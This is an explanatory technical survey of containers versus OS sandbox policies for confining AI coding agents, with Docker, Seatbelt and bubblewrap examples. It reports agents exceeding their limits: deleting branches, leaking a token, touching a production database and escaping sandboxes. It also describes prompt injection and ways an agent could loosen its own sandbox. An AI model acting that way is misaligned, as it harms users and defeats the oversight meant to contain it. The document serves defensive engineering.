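# Containers or hand-written OS sandbox policies for running untrusted code

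## What containers and OS sandbox policies are

An AI coding agent is a program that connects a language model to a computer's command line. The model writes code, the agent runs it and returns the output, and the model produces the next step. Much of this code runs on developers' laptops, which also hold their passwords, private keys and unrelated work. Some runs on servers shared by many customers. In both places, people confine the code in a sandbox, an environment that gives it access to only some of the machine's files, network connections and other programs. The host is the real machine and its operating system, outside any sandbox.

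Containers and operating-system (OS) sandbox policies are two common ways to build a sandbox. A container gives code its own, almost empty view of a machine, and someone then adds what the code needs. An OS sandbox policy, also called a profile, leaves the code on the host and sets rules for what it may do there.

### Why agent code counts as untrusted

The most obvious reason is that models make mistakes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, keeps an internal log of these mistakes, and its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes some of them. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to alter a production database. In each case the model went further than the user intended, and no attacker was involved.

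The problem remains with better models. They make fewer obvious errors, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that they are also better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and Claude models have occasionally escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

Attackers can also steer an agent. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page, a file or a tool's output, and the agent mistakes it for instructions. Any code the agent then writes is in effect the attacker's, and it runs with the user's rights. Malicious code can also arrive in software packages, since agents routinely install libraries from public collections where anyone can publish. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper on a sandbox for agents on Macs, mentions a variant specific to language models, in which the model invents a plausible package name and a malicious package exists under that name. The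 paper treats the agent itself as the adversary, whatever the reason for its behaviour. That seems right, because a sandbox has to hold in all of these cases and cannot tell them apart.

Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command, but this safeguard worked badly. Anthropic reports that, according to usage data, people approved roughly 93% of the prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew.

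*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the approval rate for permission prompts at 97%, which proves little by itself because most commands are harmless. It also describes a more telling experiment, in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to argue for an automated reviewer, so a developer guarding a personal laptop may well do better. The decline over a session is harder to attribute to the setting.

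The automated reviewer, a second model that checks each command, blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, Anthropic found that it missed 17%. Any reviewer, human or automated, that judges commands one at a time will let some bad ones through. A sandbox limits what a command can reach, whether or not anybody recognised it as dangerous. Yet in an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox.

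### The kernel and system calls

A program must ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, for access to the disk or the network. Each request is a system call, such as a call to open a file, start a program, or connect to a remote machine. *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (shayon.dev, 2026), an engineer's essay, counts roughly 340 system calls in Linux, backed by tens of millions of lines of kernel code. Everything a program does to the machine goes through system calls, so they are the natural place to enforce rules.

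A sandbox can fail in two ways. Its rules may be too loose, so the kernel correctly grants a request that nobody meant to allow. Or the kernel may have a bug that a program can exploit through a permitted system call to bypass the rules, since the kernel enforces them. An escape occurs when code reaches something on the host that the sandbox should have blocked.

### What a container consists of

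A container is a group of processes (running programs) that share the host's kernel but have their own view of files, processes and network. A container runtime, such as the widely used runc, assembles each container from several kernel features, because Linux has no single container feature.

Containers get most of their isolation from namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own version of something that the whole machine would otherwise share, and Linux has eight kinds. A process namespace lets a program see only the processes in its container, a mount namespace gives it its own file tree, and a network namespace gives it its own addresses and ports. A user namespace lets a process act as administrator inside the container while it counts as an ordinary user outside. Salaün, who developed a rival mechanism, points out in the paper *Landlock* that namespaces create views of the kernel's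 resources and do not enforce access policies. For files, a separate view is often enough, since code cannot open a path that does not exist in it.

Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container may use, which stops a runaway program from bringing down the machine. They do not prevent one container from accessing another's data, according to the security documentation for Docker, the best-known container software.

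Linux also divides the administrator's rights into separate capabilities, such as loading new code into the kernel or attaching a disk. Docker keeps a limited set and drops the rest, so an "administrator" inside a container is much less powerful than the real one. Docker also applies a seccomp filter, a list of rules for which system calls a process may make. The default filter blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls. Ordinary programs don't need most of those 44, such as the calls that reboot the machine, change its clock or load kernel modules.

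A container's files come from an image, a packaged file tree that typically holds a small Linux system, some programming tools and the libraries a project needs. The image does not include the developer's home directory. To let an agent work on real code, the user adds a bind mount, which makes a host directory visible inside the container. This is usually the workspace, the project directory in which the agent is allowed to work. Docker places no limit on what a user may mount, and according to its documentation, a container given the host's entire disk can change anything on it. The background service that starts Docker containers runs with full administrator rights by default, so whoever controls it effectively controls the host.

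Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so Docker on a Mac runs them all inside one Linux virtual machine, according to shayon.dev. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel, and the virtual machine adds another layer of isolation between them and macOS.

### What an OS sandbox policy consists of

Under an OS sandbox policy the process stays among the host's real files, and the kernel checks its requests against a set of rules. The macOS version is Seatbelt, whose profiles use a small language, SBPL. Here is a complete profile, for an imaginary user named Ana:

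```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/project"))
```

This is a default-deny policy, which forbids everything that no rule allows. A process under it may only read the files in Ana's project, so it may not write a file, open a network connection or start another program. Hardly any real program could work like that, so real profiles are much longer. Chromium's *The Mac Sandbox*, a guide for developers of the open-source browser behind Chrome, tells them to begin with the deny line, run the program, log every refusal, and then decide case by case whether the program needs the access.

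A default-allow policy turns this round and allows everything that no rule forbids:

```
(version 1)
(allow default)
(deny file-read* (subpath "/Users/ana/.ssh"))
```

This profile keeps a process from reading the keys Ana uses to log in to other machines. The process can still read her browser cookies and cloud passwords and use the network, because nobody wrote a rule against it. A missing rule in a default-deny profile breaks the program, so somebody notices, but a missing rule in a default-allow profile causes no visible failure. That is a problem when the confined program is an agent, because Anthropic has observed that capable models get around "restrictions nobody thought to write down".

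Seatbelt restrictions cover a process and its children. They do not close files that the process has already opened, so it matters when a program applies its profile. Apple has never published documentation for SBPL, according to kerrnel and rsesek, two Chromium engineers who wrote their own short guide.

Linux has no single counterpart to Seatbelt. It has several partial ones, which people combine.

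- **Seccomp filters** work outside containers too. A filter can check the number of a system call and the raw values passed with it, but it cannot follow a pointer into memory, and a file's name sits behind a pointer. It can therefore block the opening of files in general and cannot tell a private key from a source file. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* page says flatly that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox"; it is a part from which to build one.

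- **Landlock** lets an ordinary program restrict its own access, with no administrator involved. As Salaün (2026), in *Landlock*, the kernel's guide to the feature, sets out, the program first lists the kinds of action it wants to control, for instance writing files or connecting to network ports. The kernel then denies all of those except where a rule allows them. Kinds of action that the program left off the list stay open, so Landlock is default-deny only within that list. The restrictions pass to every process that the program starts afterwards, and no process can lift them.

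- **AppArmor and SELinux** are policies that an administrator sets for the whole machine. AppArmor attaches a profile to each program. A program without a profile runs unconfined, with only the ordinary Linux file permissions to hold it back, as the Linux kernel documentation's *AppArmor* page explains. That makes AppArmor default-allow for the machine as a whole, even where individual profiles are strict. SELinux labels processes and files and decides which labels may touch which, and Red Hat's *Using SELinux* gives its default action as deny.

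- **Bubblewrap** is a small tool that builds a restricted view of the host out of namespaces, without an image. It starts a program in an empty file tree and mounts into that tree whichever host directories its caller names, read-only if the caller asks for that.

### Where the two overlap

Containers and OS sandbox policies overlap. Bubblewrap's manual page, Arch Linux's *bwrap*, describes it as a "container setup utility". It creates namespaces, drops capabilities and can load a seccomp filter, using the same kernel features from which Docker makes containers. Docker also uses sandbox policies. It ships an AppArmor template for its containers and can put them under SELinux, though SELinux support is off by default. Red Hat (2025), which maintains its own SELinux policies, calls this default a big mistake and credits SELinux with blocking most container escapes of the past decade. Prasakis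 groups containers, bubblewrap, Landlock and Seatbelt together as isolation on a shared kernel, and a serious kernel bug can defeat any of them.

The choice between a container and a policy is partly about mechanism, but much of it is about what the code can access at the start. A container starts with an image and includes host files only where someone mounts them. An agent's sandbox policy usually starts with the host's filesystem. For example, Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and its sandbox leaves files readable, limits writing to the workspace and blocks egress (network traffic leaving the sandbox) by default. These starting points are conventions that people can change. Running bubblewrap on an unpacked image effectively creates a container, and mounting a whole home directory into a Docker container restores most of what the image left out.

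Docker and Bubblewrap also differ in who writes the rules. The Docker project, which has a very large number of users, sets default rules and revises them as problems turn up. Its seccomp filter now blocks programs from using the kernel's built-in cryptographic functions, because a 2026 flaw let code in a container gain extra privileges through them. Users get that change without having to understand it. Bubblewrap has no such defaults. Unless its caller asks for more, it separates the file view and leaves the network shared with the host. According to its README, Bubblewrap is "not a complete, ready-made sandbox", and whoever supplies its arguments is responsible for the security model.

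A hand-written policy is one that someone writes for a single product or use, including policies that a product's code generates each time it runs. Each policy has to be checked separately. Chromium sends every new Mac profile to designated reviewers, but a developer who writes a policy for a single agent may have no reviewers.

How much this matters depends on the threat. According to shayon.dev, the main threat on a laptop is a mostly helpful agent that reads the wrong file or sends data to the wrong place. On a server that runs strangers' code, the main threat is a program written to attack the kernel.

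Three positions have formed around these differences:

- Supporters of containers hold that untrusted code should start with an image that contains nothing worth stealing, under defaults that a large project maintains and a careful user can tighten further.
- Supporters of policies written for the agent hold that a coding agent has to work with the developer's real files and tools, and that rules made for that job can confine it there more closely than a general-purpose container would.
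- Supporters of a separate kernel hold that hostile code should never make its requests directly to the host's kernel, and would run it under gVisor, a kernel written as an ordinary program that answers a container's system calls in the host kernel's place, or in a microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine with a kernel of its own.

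## The case for containers

People who argue for containers usually want to leave an agent to work alone. Warski, a software developer, wanted Claude Code to take on an issue, write the tests and code, and open a pull request (a proposed change that others can review). Warski didn't want the agent to leak a private SSH key or read anything outside the project, so running it on the host with permission prompts off was "out of the question", and Warski used a container instead. In *Sandboxing Your Agent in a DevContainer*, another developer, codingwithroby, describes approving every command on the host and still feeling nervous. codingwithroby now lets the agent run unsupervised in a container for twenty minutes at a time and says it has no access to the SSH keys.

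The container has no copy of those keys, so nobody had to write a rule to protect them. Supporters of containers want all untrusted code to start without access to such data.

### What happens when a container starts

Suppose that Ana, from the earlier examples, has a Linux machine and types this:

```
docker run -it -v /home/ana/project:/workspace agent-image bash
```

The `-v` option asks for one bind mount, and `bash` is the program to run, a command line. Docker then goes through these steps:

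1. The `docker` command sends the request to the Docker daemon, the background service that manages containers. If the machine has no copy of the image, the daemon downloads one.
2. The daemon calls on runc, which creates the namespaces and a control group. The container's file tree is the image plus an empty layer that collects any changes.
3. Runc attaches Ana's project to that tree at `/workspace`.
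4. Docker connects the container to a virtual network switch, through which it can reach the internet unless Ana turns that off.
5. Runc drops most capabilities, loads the seccomp filter and starts `bash`.

Ana sees a small Linux system inside the container. The path `/home/ana/.ssh` does not exist there, and the process list shows only the container's processes. Her project's real files are under `/workspace`, and any change there appears on the host at once. The `/proc` directory also shows some facts about the host, including its kernel version and amount of memory.

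The program runs as root, the administrator account. Docker leaves user namespaces off by default, so the program has the same user number as root on the host, and files it creates in the workspace belong to the host's root. Docker limits the program by removing most of its capabilities, the roughly forty separate powers into which Linux divides root's authority. Red Hat lists the fourteen that Docker keeps, which include the powers to change a file's owner, ignore file permissions, switch to another user and send hand-made network packets. Docker drops the rest, including the powers to reconfigure the network and set the clock. A process in the container cannot get these back, even by running a setuid program such as `sudo`, which runs with its owner's rights.

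Root in the container can read and change every file in a bind mount, whatever the file's permissions, so marking a file as private does not protect it there.

The seccomp filter works as an allowlist. By default it answers a system call with "permission denied", and a long list of exceptions names the calls that programs may make. Docker gives reasons for the important blocks, and most fall into a few groups:

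| Reason for the block | Examples |
|---|---|
| The resource has no namespace, so a change would affect the whole host | Setting the clock; using the kernel's store of keys |
| The call changes the kernel itself | Loading a module; loading a replacement kernel |
| The call would build new views inside the container | Mounting a file system; creating most kinds of namespace |
| The call can reveal what the host or other processes are doing | Performance tracing; reading another process's memory |
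| The call has led to escapes before | `io_uring`, a fast way to read and write; opening files by an internal handle |

Docker's table of significant blocked system calls has 55 rows, although Docker gives the total as around 44. Some rows are for obsolete calls and others for calls that the filter blocks only in certain uses, so the total depends on how one counts. The filter allows everything that ordinary development needs, including reading and writing files, starting programs and making network connections, so it does not protect Ana's keys. It does reduce the amount of kernel code that a hostile program can attack. Docker describes it as "moderately protective", because a stricter default would break more programs.

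### A hardened run command

Docker's defaults have to suit web servers and databases as well as agents. Someone who only wants to run a script that an agent has written can close much more:

```
docker run --rm \
  --network none \
  --read-only \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --pids-limit 100 \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --tmpfs /tmp:size=100m \
  -v /home/ana/project:/workspace \
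  agent-image python /workspace/task.py
```

This is a variation on the command in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, with a writable project in place of a read-only one.

| Option | Effect |
|---|---|
| `--rm` | Docker deletes the container when the script ends. |
| `--network none` | The script cannot connect to other machines or look up their names. |
| `--read-only` | The script cannot change the image's files, for instance by replacing a system tool. |
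| `--cap-drop ALL` | The container loses the fourteen remaining capabilities too. |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Setuid programs no longer give anyone extra rights. |
| `--pids-limit 100` | The container can hold at most 100 processes, which stops a program that keeps copying itself. |
| `--user 1000:1000` | The script runs as an ordinary user with Ana's user number. |
| `--tmpfs /tmp:size=100m` | The script gets 100 MB of scratch space in memory, which disappears at the end. |
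| `-v ...` | The script can read and write the project, the one host directory in view. |

The `--user` option runs the script under Ana's user ID, partly because root can't write to her files once it has lost the power to ignore file permissions. The default seccomp filter still applies because the command doesn't replace it.

An agent inside this container could not contact its language model because the container has no network. The command therefore suits designs where the agent runs outside it and sends in only the code. Anthropic's version runs the whole agent inside the container and mounts a socket (a special file through which programs exchange data) connected to a proxy on the host, which forwards approved traffic.

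The script can still reach the following:

- every file in the project, to read, change or delete, including the Git history and any passwords stored there (Anthropic warns about `.env` files and tokens for package registries in particular);
- every file and program in the image, and any environment variables that the image or Ana has set;
- the scratch space in `/tmp`, and a small shared-memory directory that Docker adds;
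- as much of the host's processor time and memory as it can get, because the command sets no limit on either, and free disk space through the project directory;
- the host's kernel, through every system call that the filter allows;
- the facts about the host in `/proc`;
- whoever reads its output. If an agent outside the container reads it, the script can print a prompt injection or a password, and the agent may well have a network connection.

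Anthropic's command adds limits of two processors and 2 GB of memory, which solve most of the resource problem. The writable project is harder to give up, because an agent has to deliver its work somehow. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes one way to do without it. The sandbox sees the host's repository read-only, and the agent works on its own copy. At the end of each day, the user fetches the agent's branches and decides which to merge. Nothing the agent writes gets into the real project until then.

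Others have arrived at nearly the same options. Winninger's container for a coding agent has a read-only root, no capabilities, no new privileges and a limit of 200 processes. NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening* recommends the same for an agent image, except that it restores one capability, for opening low-numbered network ports, and allows 512 processes. It also notes that the file used to build an image cannot make a container drop capabilities, so whoever starts the container has to request this every time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies similar settings to agents that manage clusters of servers.

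There is something close to a standard recipe for hardening a container, but not all of its users think it is enough. Winninger rates the container below a virtual machine and uses it only for work that needs the GPU. Podala Narasimha runs generated code under gVisor or in a small virtual machine, because a single kernel flaw can let code escape a container. Even Docker gives each agent a microVM in Docker Sandboxes, its free product for coding agents.

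### Few openings, and rules that many people maintain

The main argument for containers is that they leave the user fewer security decisions to get right. The user chooses which directories to mount, whether to allow a network connection, and which passwords to hand over. Docker supplies the rules about system calls and capabilities, so the user can run a container safely without knowing what most of those calls do. Someone who writes a sandbox policy from scratch may have to work out those rules as well.

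If Ana forgets to give the container a directory that the build needs, the build stops and she notices, as she would with a missing rule in a default-deny policy. If a tool saves a new password in her home directory next month, the container won't include it, and she doesn't have to change anything. A policy that leaves the home directory readable would need another rule for that file. A strict default-deny policy for files would also block access to it, so this advantage comes from denying access by default more than from using a container.

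The rules that Ana takes from Docker are difficult to write. One example comes from Moby, the open-source project behind Docker. Programs use the `clone` system call to start processes, and with certain flags it also creates namespaces. Docker's filter checks the flags and blocks only the calls that would create namespaces. Linux later added a successor, `clone3`, which keeps its flags in memory, where a seccomp filter cannot read them. Allowing `clone3` would have let containers create namespaces, but blocking it with the usual permission error would not have prompted programs to try `clone` instead. In 2021 Daniel Berrangé, an engineer at Red Hat, submitted a fix that makes the filter return the error for a nonexistent system call, so programs fall back to `clone`. Few people writing a filter for one agent would know about this problem.

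The same maintainers decide whether containers may use each new system call. Of five calls added in Linux 5.12 to 5.16, Moby allowed three in every container and two only in containers with a powerful administrative capability. Because the filter is an allowlist, it blocks any call the maintainers haven't yet considered.

There is some evidence that this work is effective. Docker lists kernel flaws that its defaults made harmless in containers before anyone had fixed them. One, from 2016, could have let an ordinary program gain administrator's rights through the kernel's store of keys, but the filter already blocked access to that store. More than a dozen others came from user namespaces, which give ordinary programs access to parts of the kernel once reserved for administrators. Code in a default container cannot create a user namespace, so it could not exploit these flaws.

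The list deserves some caution because Docker compiled it, calls it a sample, and includes no flaw more recent than 2016. It also includes flaws that the defaults did not fully block. For example, they did not stop two flaws in the kernel's handling of interrupts, and they blocked "Dirty COW", a flaw in the kernel's memory system, only partly and only on some systems. The default filter also did not block the 2026 flaw in the kernel's cryptographic functions until Docker changed the filter.

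Anthropic is less positive about the starting point. Its deployment guide rates the isolation strength of containers as "setup dependent" and that of its own policy-based tool, sandbox-runtime, as "good (secure defaults)". Anthropic is rating its own tool, but its description of containers seems fair, because nobody maintains Ana's choice of mounts and network access the way Docker's maintainers maintain the system-call filter.

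### Agents that run unattended

A container can also hold the whole agent. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands the agent runs and any processes they start. The agent's file-editing tools, hooks (commands a user has set to run at certain moments) and MCP servers (helper programs that connect an agent to other services) run outside it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* therefore calls the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work, and tells users who switch off permission prompts to put the entire agent in a container, a virtual machine or sandbox-runtime. Sandbox-runtime provides this coverage without a container by applying a Seatbelt or bubblewrap policy to the whole process. Anthropic recommends a container for companies that build their own agents with its development kit.

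On a developer's machine, the container is usually a development container, or dev container. A code editor on the host connects to a container that holds the project, the command line and the build tools. The developer edits as usual, while everything they run, including the agent, runs inside the container. Anthropic's *Development containers* describes a reference version made of three files. One lists the mounts and settings, one builds the image, and one sets up a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic except to approved domains. The agent runs as an ordinary user, because Claude Code won't start as root with permission prompts turned off. With this setup, Anthropic supports running the agent unattended with those prompts off.

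The firewall weakens Docker's default protection, because a script that sets firewall rules inside a container needs `NET_ADMIN`, the capability to administer the network, which Docker normally drops. Docker says the absence of this capability blocked several kernel flaws from 2016. The reference container also adds `NET_RAW`, which is among the fourteen capabilities that Docker keeps by default. According to codingwithroby, the script fails silently if someone leaves these capabilities out, and the user then has "False confidence and no actual isolation." Anthropic says that users can skip the script and filter traffic outside the container, which seems better where someone can manage it. Anthropic also offers these files as a working example, not a maintained base image, so users benefit from shared maintenance of Docker's filter but not of this firewall.

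OpenAI advises some users of its coding agent, Codex, to rely on a container instead of Codex's own sandbox. Codex normally confines its commands with Seatbelt on a Mac and with bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. Inside a Docker container, the Linux sandbox may not start, because it has to create namespaces and the container may forbid that. In that case, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* tells users to "configure your Docker container to provide the isolation you need" and then run Codex with its own sandbox off. This is a fallback for people who already use Docker, and on an ordinary laptop OpenAI still relies on an OS sandbox policy. Its hosted service, Codex cloud, uses containers.

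The alternative is to loosen the container until the inner sandbox works. OpenAI's example dev container includes bubblewrap for people who want both layers. But according to shayon.dev, developers who nest sandboxes often turn on Docker's privileged mode, which removes the seccomp filter, the capability limits and the device restrictions. Even with the inner sandbox, the result is arguably weaker than a plain container.

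Although these dev containers are meant to hold untrusted code, both companies warn users to run them only with repositories they trust, because a container protects the host but does little to protect its own contents. An agent running without permission prompts can send anything it finds inside, including the login credentials for Claude Code or Codex, to any destination the network rules allow. A container works best when it holds little worth stealing, but an agent that logs in to its own model service brings credentials into it.

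### When the image lacks the user's tools

People most often complain that containers are inconvenient, because a container image has none of the compilers, databases and settings that a developer has collected on their own machine over years.

Supporters answer that a project should list its tools anyway, and the file that builds the image does this. Once a team has written that file, every member gets the same environment. Dev containers make setup easier with "features", ready-made installers that a user adds with a line or two of configuration. Anthropic publishes a feature for Claude Code that works in any dev container.

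A missing library during a task is more awkward, because the agent can't download it when the network is closed. Codex cloud deals with this by splitting the work into two phases. In the setup phase, the container has a network connection and any passwords it needs, and it installs what the project lists. Codex cloud then removes the passwords, and the agent works offline by default. The same approach works on a laptop if you build the image with a connection and then run it with `--network none`.

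This answers much of the complaint but not all of it. Warski knew what the container should do and still needed a couple of hours to set it up. Anthropic rates the setup effort as medium for a dev container and minimal for its built-in sandbox on a Mac. Some tools, such as Apple's for building iPhone apps, run only on macOS and cannot go into a Linux image, so an agent that has to compile an iPhone app needs another kind of sandbox.

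### The Docker daemon and rootless containers

The second objection is that, to confine a program that should have few rights, Ana installs the Docker daemon, a service with full rights. The daemon accepts commands through a socket. As iximiuz Labs explains, Docker by default lets any user who can open the socket give any command, including one that mounts the host's entire disk.

A separate program with fixed options has to start an agent's containers. If the agent runs on the host and types its own `docker run` commands, it can choose its own mounts, and the container doesn't confine it. The same is true of an agent inside a container with the Docker socket mounted. Docker's documentation similarly warns that websites that create containers on request must check every parameter, so that a malicious user can't create arbitrary containers.

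On a Mac the daemon is root only in Docker's Linux virtual machine, though it can also reach the Mac folders that the virtual machine shares. On Linux the reply to the objection is rootless containers. In rootless mode an ordinary user starts the daemon, and the daemon and all its containers live in a user namespace that translates user numbers. Root inside a container becomes Ana's own number, 1000, outside it. The other numbers inside become numbers that nobody on the host uses. The program can still install packages in its container, but if it escapes, the host treats it as Ana. Nothing in this arrangement has root's power over the host, so a flaw in the daemon cannot hand that power over. (In the hardened command Ana would now leave out `--user 1000:1000`, because number 1000 inside no longer corresponds to her.)

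Podman, which accepts most of Docker's commands, has no daemon and can start containers as an ordinary user. Winninger runs it rootless. Docker also offers an intermediate setting that keeps the daemon running as root but maps user IDs in its containers to different IDs on the host.

Rootless mode relies on user namespaces, a kernel feature that has introduced many bugs, as Docker's own list of flaws shows. The seccomp filter stops code in the container from creating more user namespaces, but the host must let ordinary users create them, so a program outside any container can try to exploit such bugs.

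The benefit of rootless mode also depends on what the user account holds. On a server, an account that exists only to run containers has little worth stealing, and denying an intruder root is a large gain. On Ana's laptop, her account holds her SSH keys, browser cookies and cloud passwords, so an escaped program with her rights can read them all without root. Winninger's setup reduces this problem by giving the agent its own account on the host. An escaped program would then have that account's rights instead of the developer's, and the host's firewall can apply separate rules to its traffic.

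## The case for policies written for the agent

Supporters of OS sandbox policies argue against containers because a container image lacks the developer's own tools. They would instead run the agent's commands on the host and restrict what the commands can do there. OpenAI took this approach for Codex, and Anthropic did for Claude Code.

### The developer's own files and tools

In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen gives OpenAI's main reason, which is that Codex has to act on "the user's actual checkout, tools, and environment" (a checkout is a working copy of a project). The agent's tests then run with the developer's own compiler and libraries, and nobody has to build a container image first. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* similarly promotes sandbox-runtime, the open-source tool behind Claude Code's sandbox, as a way to limit file and network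 access "without the overhead of spinning up and managing a container".

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), a paper on a Linux sandbox for agents, gives two further reasons, both practical. An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a delay at the start of each one adds up. Developers often can't freely use `sudo`, so a sandbox for their machines shouldn't require administrator rights.

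Salaün, who developed Landlock, is more concerned with who writes the rules. An administrator writing a policy for a whole machine doesn't know what a program will do on a particular run, so the policy tends to be too broad. The program's developers know which files it needs. They can build the policy into the program, run their automated tests under it, and update both together.

This argument fits an ordinary program better than an agent. OpenAI's engineers know what Codex itself does, but they can't know in advance which commands a model will write. Policies for coding agents therefore mostly limit where commands can act. For example, any command may write in the workspace but almost nowhere else.

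These limits let the agent stop asking about every command. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex runs commands without a prompt while they stay inside the sandbox and requests approval when they need more access. Claude Code can do the same once the user turns on its sandbox. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

The 84% figure measures interruptions, not whether people answered the remaining prompts more carefully or how much damage the sandbox prevented. It also compares Claude Code with and without a sandbox. A container with prompts turned off eliminates these interruptions entirely, so the figure is a good argument for sandboxing but not for choosing a policy over a container.

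### A Seatbelt profile, line by line

On a Mac, Codex writes a Seatbelt profile and starts each command under it. Vaughan, in *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals*, gives a simplified version. Here it is for Ana's project, with two lines added so that a command can start other programs:

```
(version 1)
(deny default)
(allow process-exec)
(allow process-fork)
(allow file-read*)
(allow file-write*
  (subpath "/Users/ana/project"))
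(deny file-write*
  (subpath "/Users/ana/project/.git")
  (subpath "/Users/ana/project/.codex"))
(deny network*)
```

- `(version 1)` gives the version of the profile language.
- `(deny default)` makes this a default-deny profile.
- `(allow process-exec)` and `(allow process-fork)` let the command start programs.
- `(allow file-read*)` allows reading. The asterisk covers a family of operations, such as reading a file's contents and looking up its size. The line has no path, so it applies to the whole disk, including Ana's SSH keys.
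- `(allow file-write* ...)` allows writing in the project. `subpath` means a directory and everything below it.
- `(deny file-write* ...)` takes two directories back out of that permission.
- `(deny network*)` forbids network connections. The second line already does this, but here a reader can see it at once.

The two protected directories matter because other programs act on their contents. The `.git` directory holds the project's history and its hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before a commit. If a sandboxed command could add a hook, Ana's next commit would run it with her full rights. The `.codex` directory holds settings for Codex, so a command that could edit them might loosen its own sandbox.

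Claude Code protects a longer list of files inside the workspace. According to Anthropic, the list includes Claude Code's own settings, shell startup files and the configuration directories of two popular code editors. Claude Code protects only the hooks and the configuration file within `.git`, so an agent can commit its work from inside the sandbox. Codex makes all of `.git` read-only and requires approval for a commit. Ordinary permission rules can't lift Claude Code's protection, so the user would have to turn off file isolation altogether.

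The real Codex profile is longer than Vaughan's. *zerobox-sandboxing 0.3.3* on docs.rs, which derives from Codex, has separate files for the basic rules, the network rules and the system files a command needs when reading is restricted. It also runs only the copy of Apple's `sandbox-exec` in `/usr/bin`, in case an attacker has put a fake one elsewhere.

### The same policy in bubblewrap

On Linux, Codex gets a similar result by arranging mounts. For Ana, the command would look roughly like this:

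```
bwrap \
  --ro-bind / / \
  --bind /home/ana/project /home/ana/project \
  --ro-bind /home/ana/project/.git /home/ana/project/.git \
  --ro-bind /home/ana/project/.codex /home/ana/project/.codex \
  --dev /dev --proc /proc \
  --unshare-user --unshare-pid --unshare-net \
  --die-with-parent \
  -- bash -c "make test"
```

Bubblewrap adds the mounts in order, and each one covers whatever was at that path before.

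| Rule | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | `(allow file-read*)` | `--ro-bind / /` shows the host's whole file tree, read-only |
| Write in the project | `(allow file-write* ...)` | `--bind` mounts the project on top, writable |
| Protect `.git` and `.codex` | `(deny file-write* ...)` | `--ro-bind` mounts each of them again, read-only |
| No network | `(deny network*)` | `--unshare-net` creates a network namespace with no connection |

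The remaining options give the command its own device directory and process list, and stop it if Codex exits. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) adds that Codex then prevents the command from gaining new privileges and loads a seccomp filter to block network calls.

Mounts are awkward when a protected path doesn't exist yet. Seatbelt can forbid writing to `.codex` whether or not the directory exists, but a mount requires an existing path to attach to. Codex mounts the empty device `/dev/null` at the missing path so the command can't create a directory there. Claude Code puts an empty read-only file there and removes it afterwards. If something kills the session first, the file stays behind, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code then can't save its settings at that path until the user deletes the file.

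Codex can also restrict reading by starting from an empty file tree and mounting only selected directories, such as `/usr` and `/etc`, read-only. This is close to a container, except that the tools come from the host instead of an image.

Bubblewrap needs no daemon, but setting it up can require administrator rights. Someone usually has to install it with `sudo`, and recent versions of Ubuntu stop ordinary programs from creating the user namespaces it needs. OpenAI suggests turning that restriction off for the whole machine, while Anthropic suggests an AppArmor profile that lifts it only for bubblewrap. Anthropic's fix seems clearly better, since user namespaces have exposed many kernel bugs and other programs don't need them for this purpose.

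### Why Landlock could not protect `.git`

Landlock needs neither namespaces nor installation, because it is part of the kernel and any program can use it. Codex originally used it to restrict file access on Linux. But Landlock cannot express the third row of the table.

A Landlock rule allows actions that the policy otherwise forbids, in a directory and everything below it. No rule can take a permission away, so if Ana's policy allows writing in `/home/ana/project`, it also allows writing in `/home/ana/project/.git`.

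She could try allowing each directory in the project except `.git`, instead of the project as a whole. The agent could then edit existing source files but couldn't create a new file at the top of the project, because that requires a permission on the project directory itself, which would cover `.git` too. Adding a second Landlock policy doesn't help either, because the kernel allows only what both policies allow, and the second would also have to allow the whole project.

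OpenAI was slow to work around this on Linux. In August, OpenAI (2025) made `.git` read-only in the Mac sandbox and left the Linux version for later. That November, Willison's *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025) still described the Linux sandbox as Landlock plus seccomp. In January 2026, OpenAI added read-only mounts before the Landlock step, noting that "Landlock alone cannot prevent writes" to files like `.git`. OpenAI (2026) removed the mounts on 15 January.

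The lasting fix came in March, when Codex switched to bubblewrap by default. But the bundled copy of bubblewrap failed on some Ubuntu machines where the system's copy worked, so Codex now looks for the system's copy first (OpenAI, 2026). Landlock remains a fallback for policies simple enough for it to enforce.

A rule that takes a few lines in SBPL took about seven months to reach the default Linux sandbox. Until then, users of the same product had different protection depending on their operating system.

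### The proxy that filters egress

Neither version of Ana's policy allows network access, so a command such as `npm install`, which downloads JavaScript libraries, will fail. She wants to allow only `registry.npmjs.org`, but the kernel handles connections by IP address, and the addresses behind a domain name can change.

Claude Code solves this with a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. Anthropic describes how it works:

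1. Claude Code starts the proxy on the host, outside the sandbox.
2. The operating system closes the direct routes to the network. On Linux, the command runs in a network namespace with no connection, and a socket leads out to the proxy. On a Mac, Seatbelt blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
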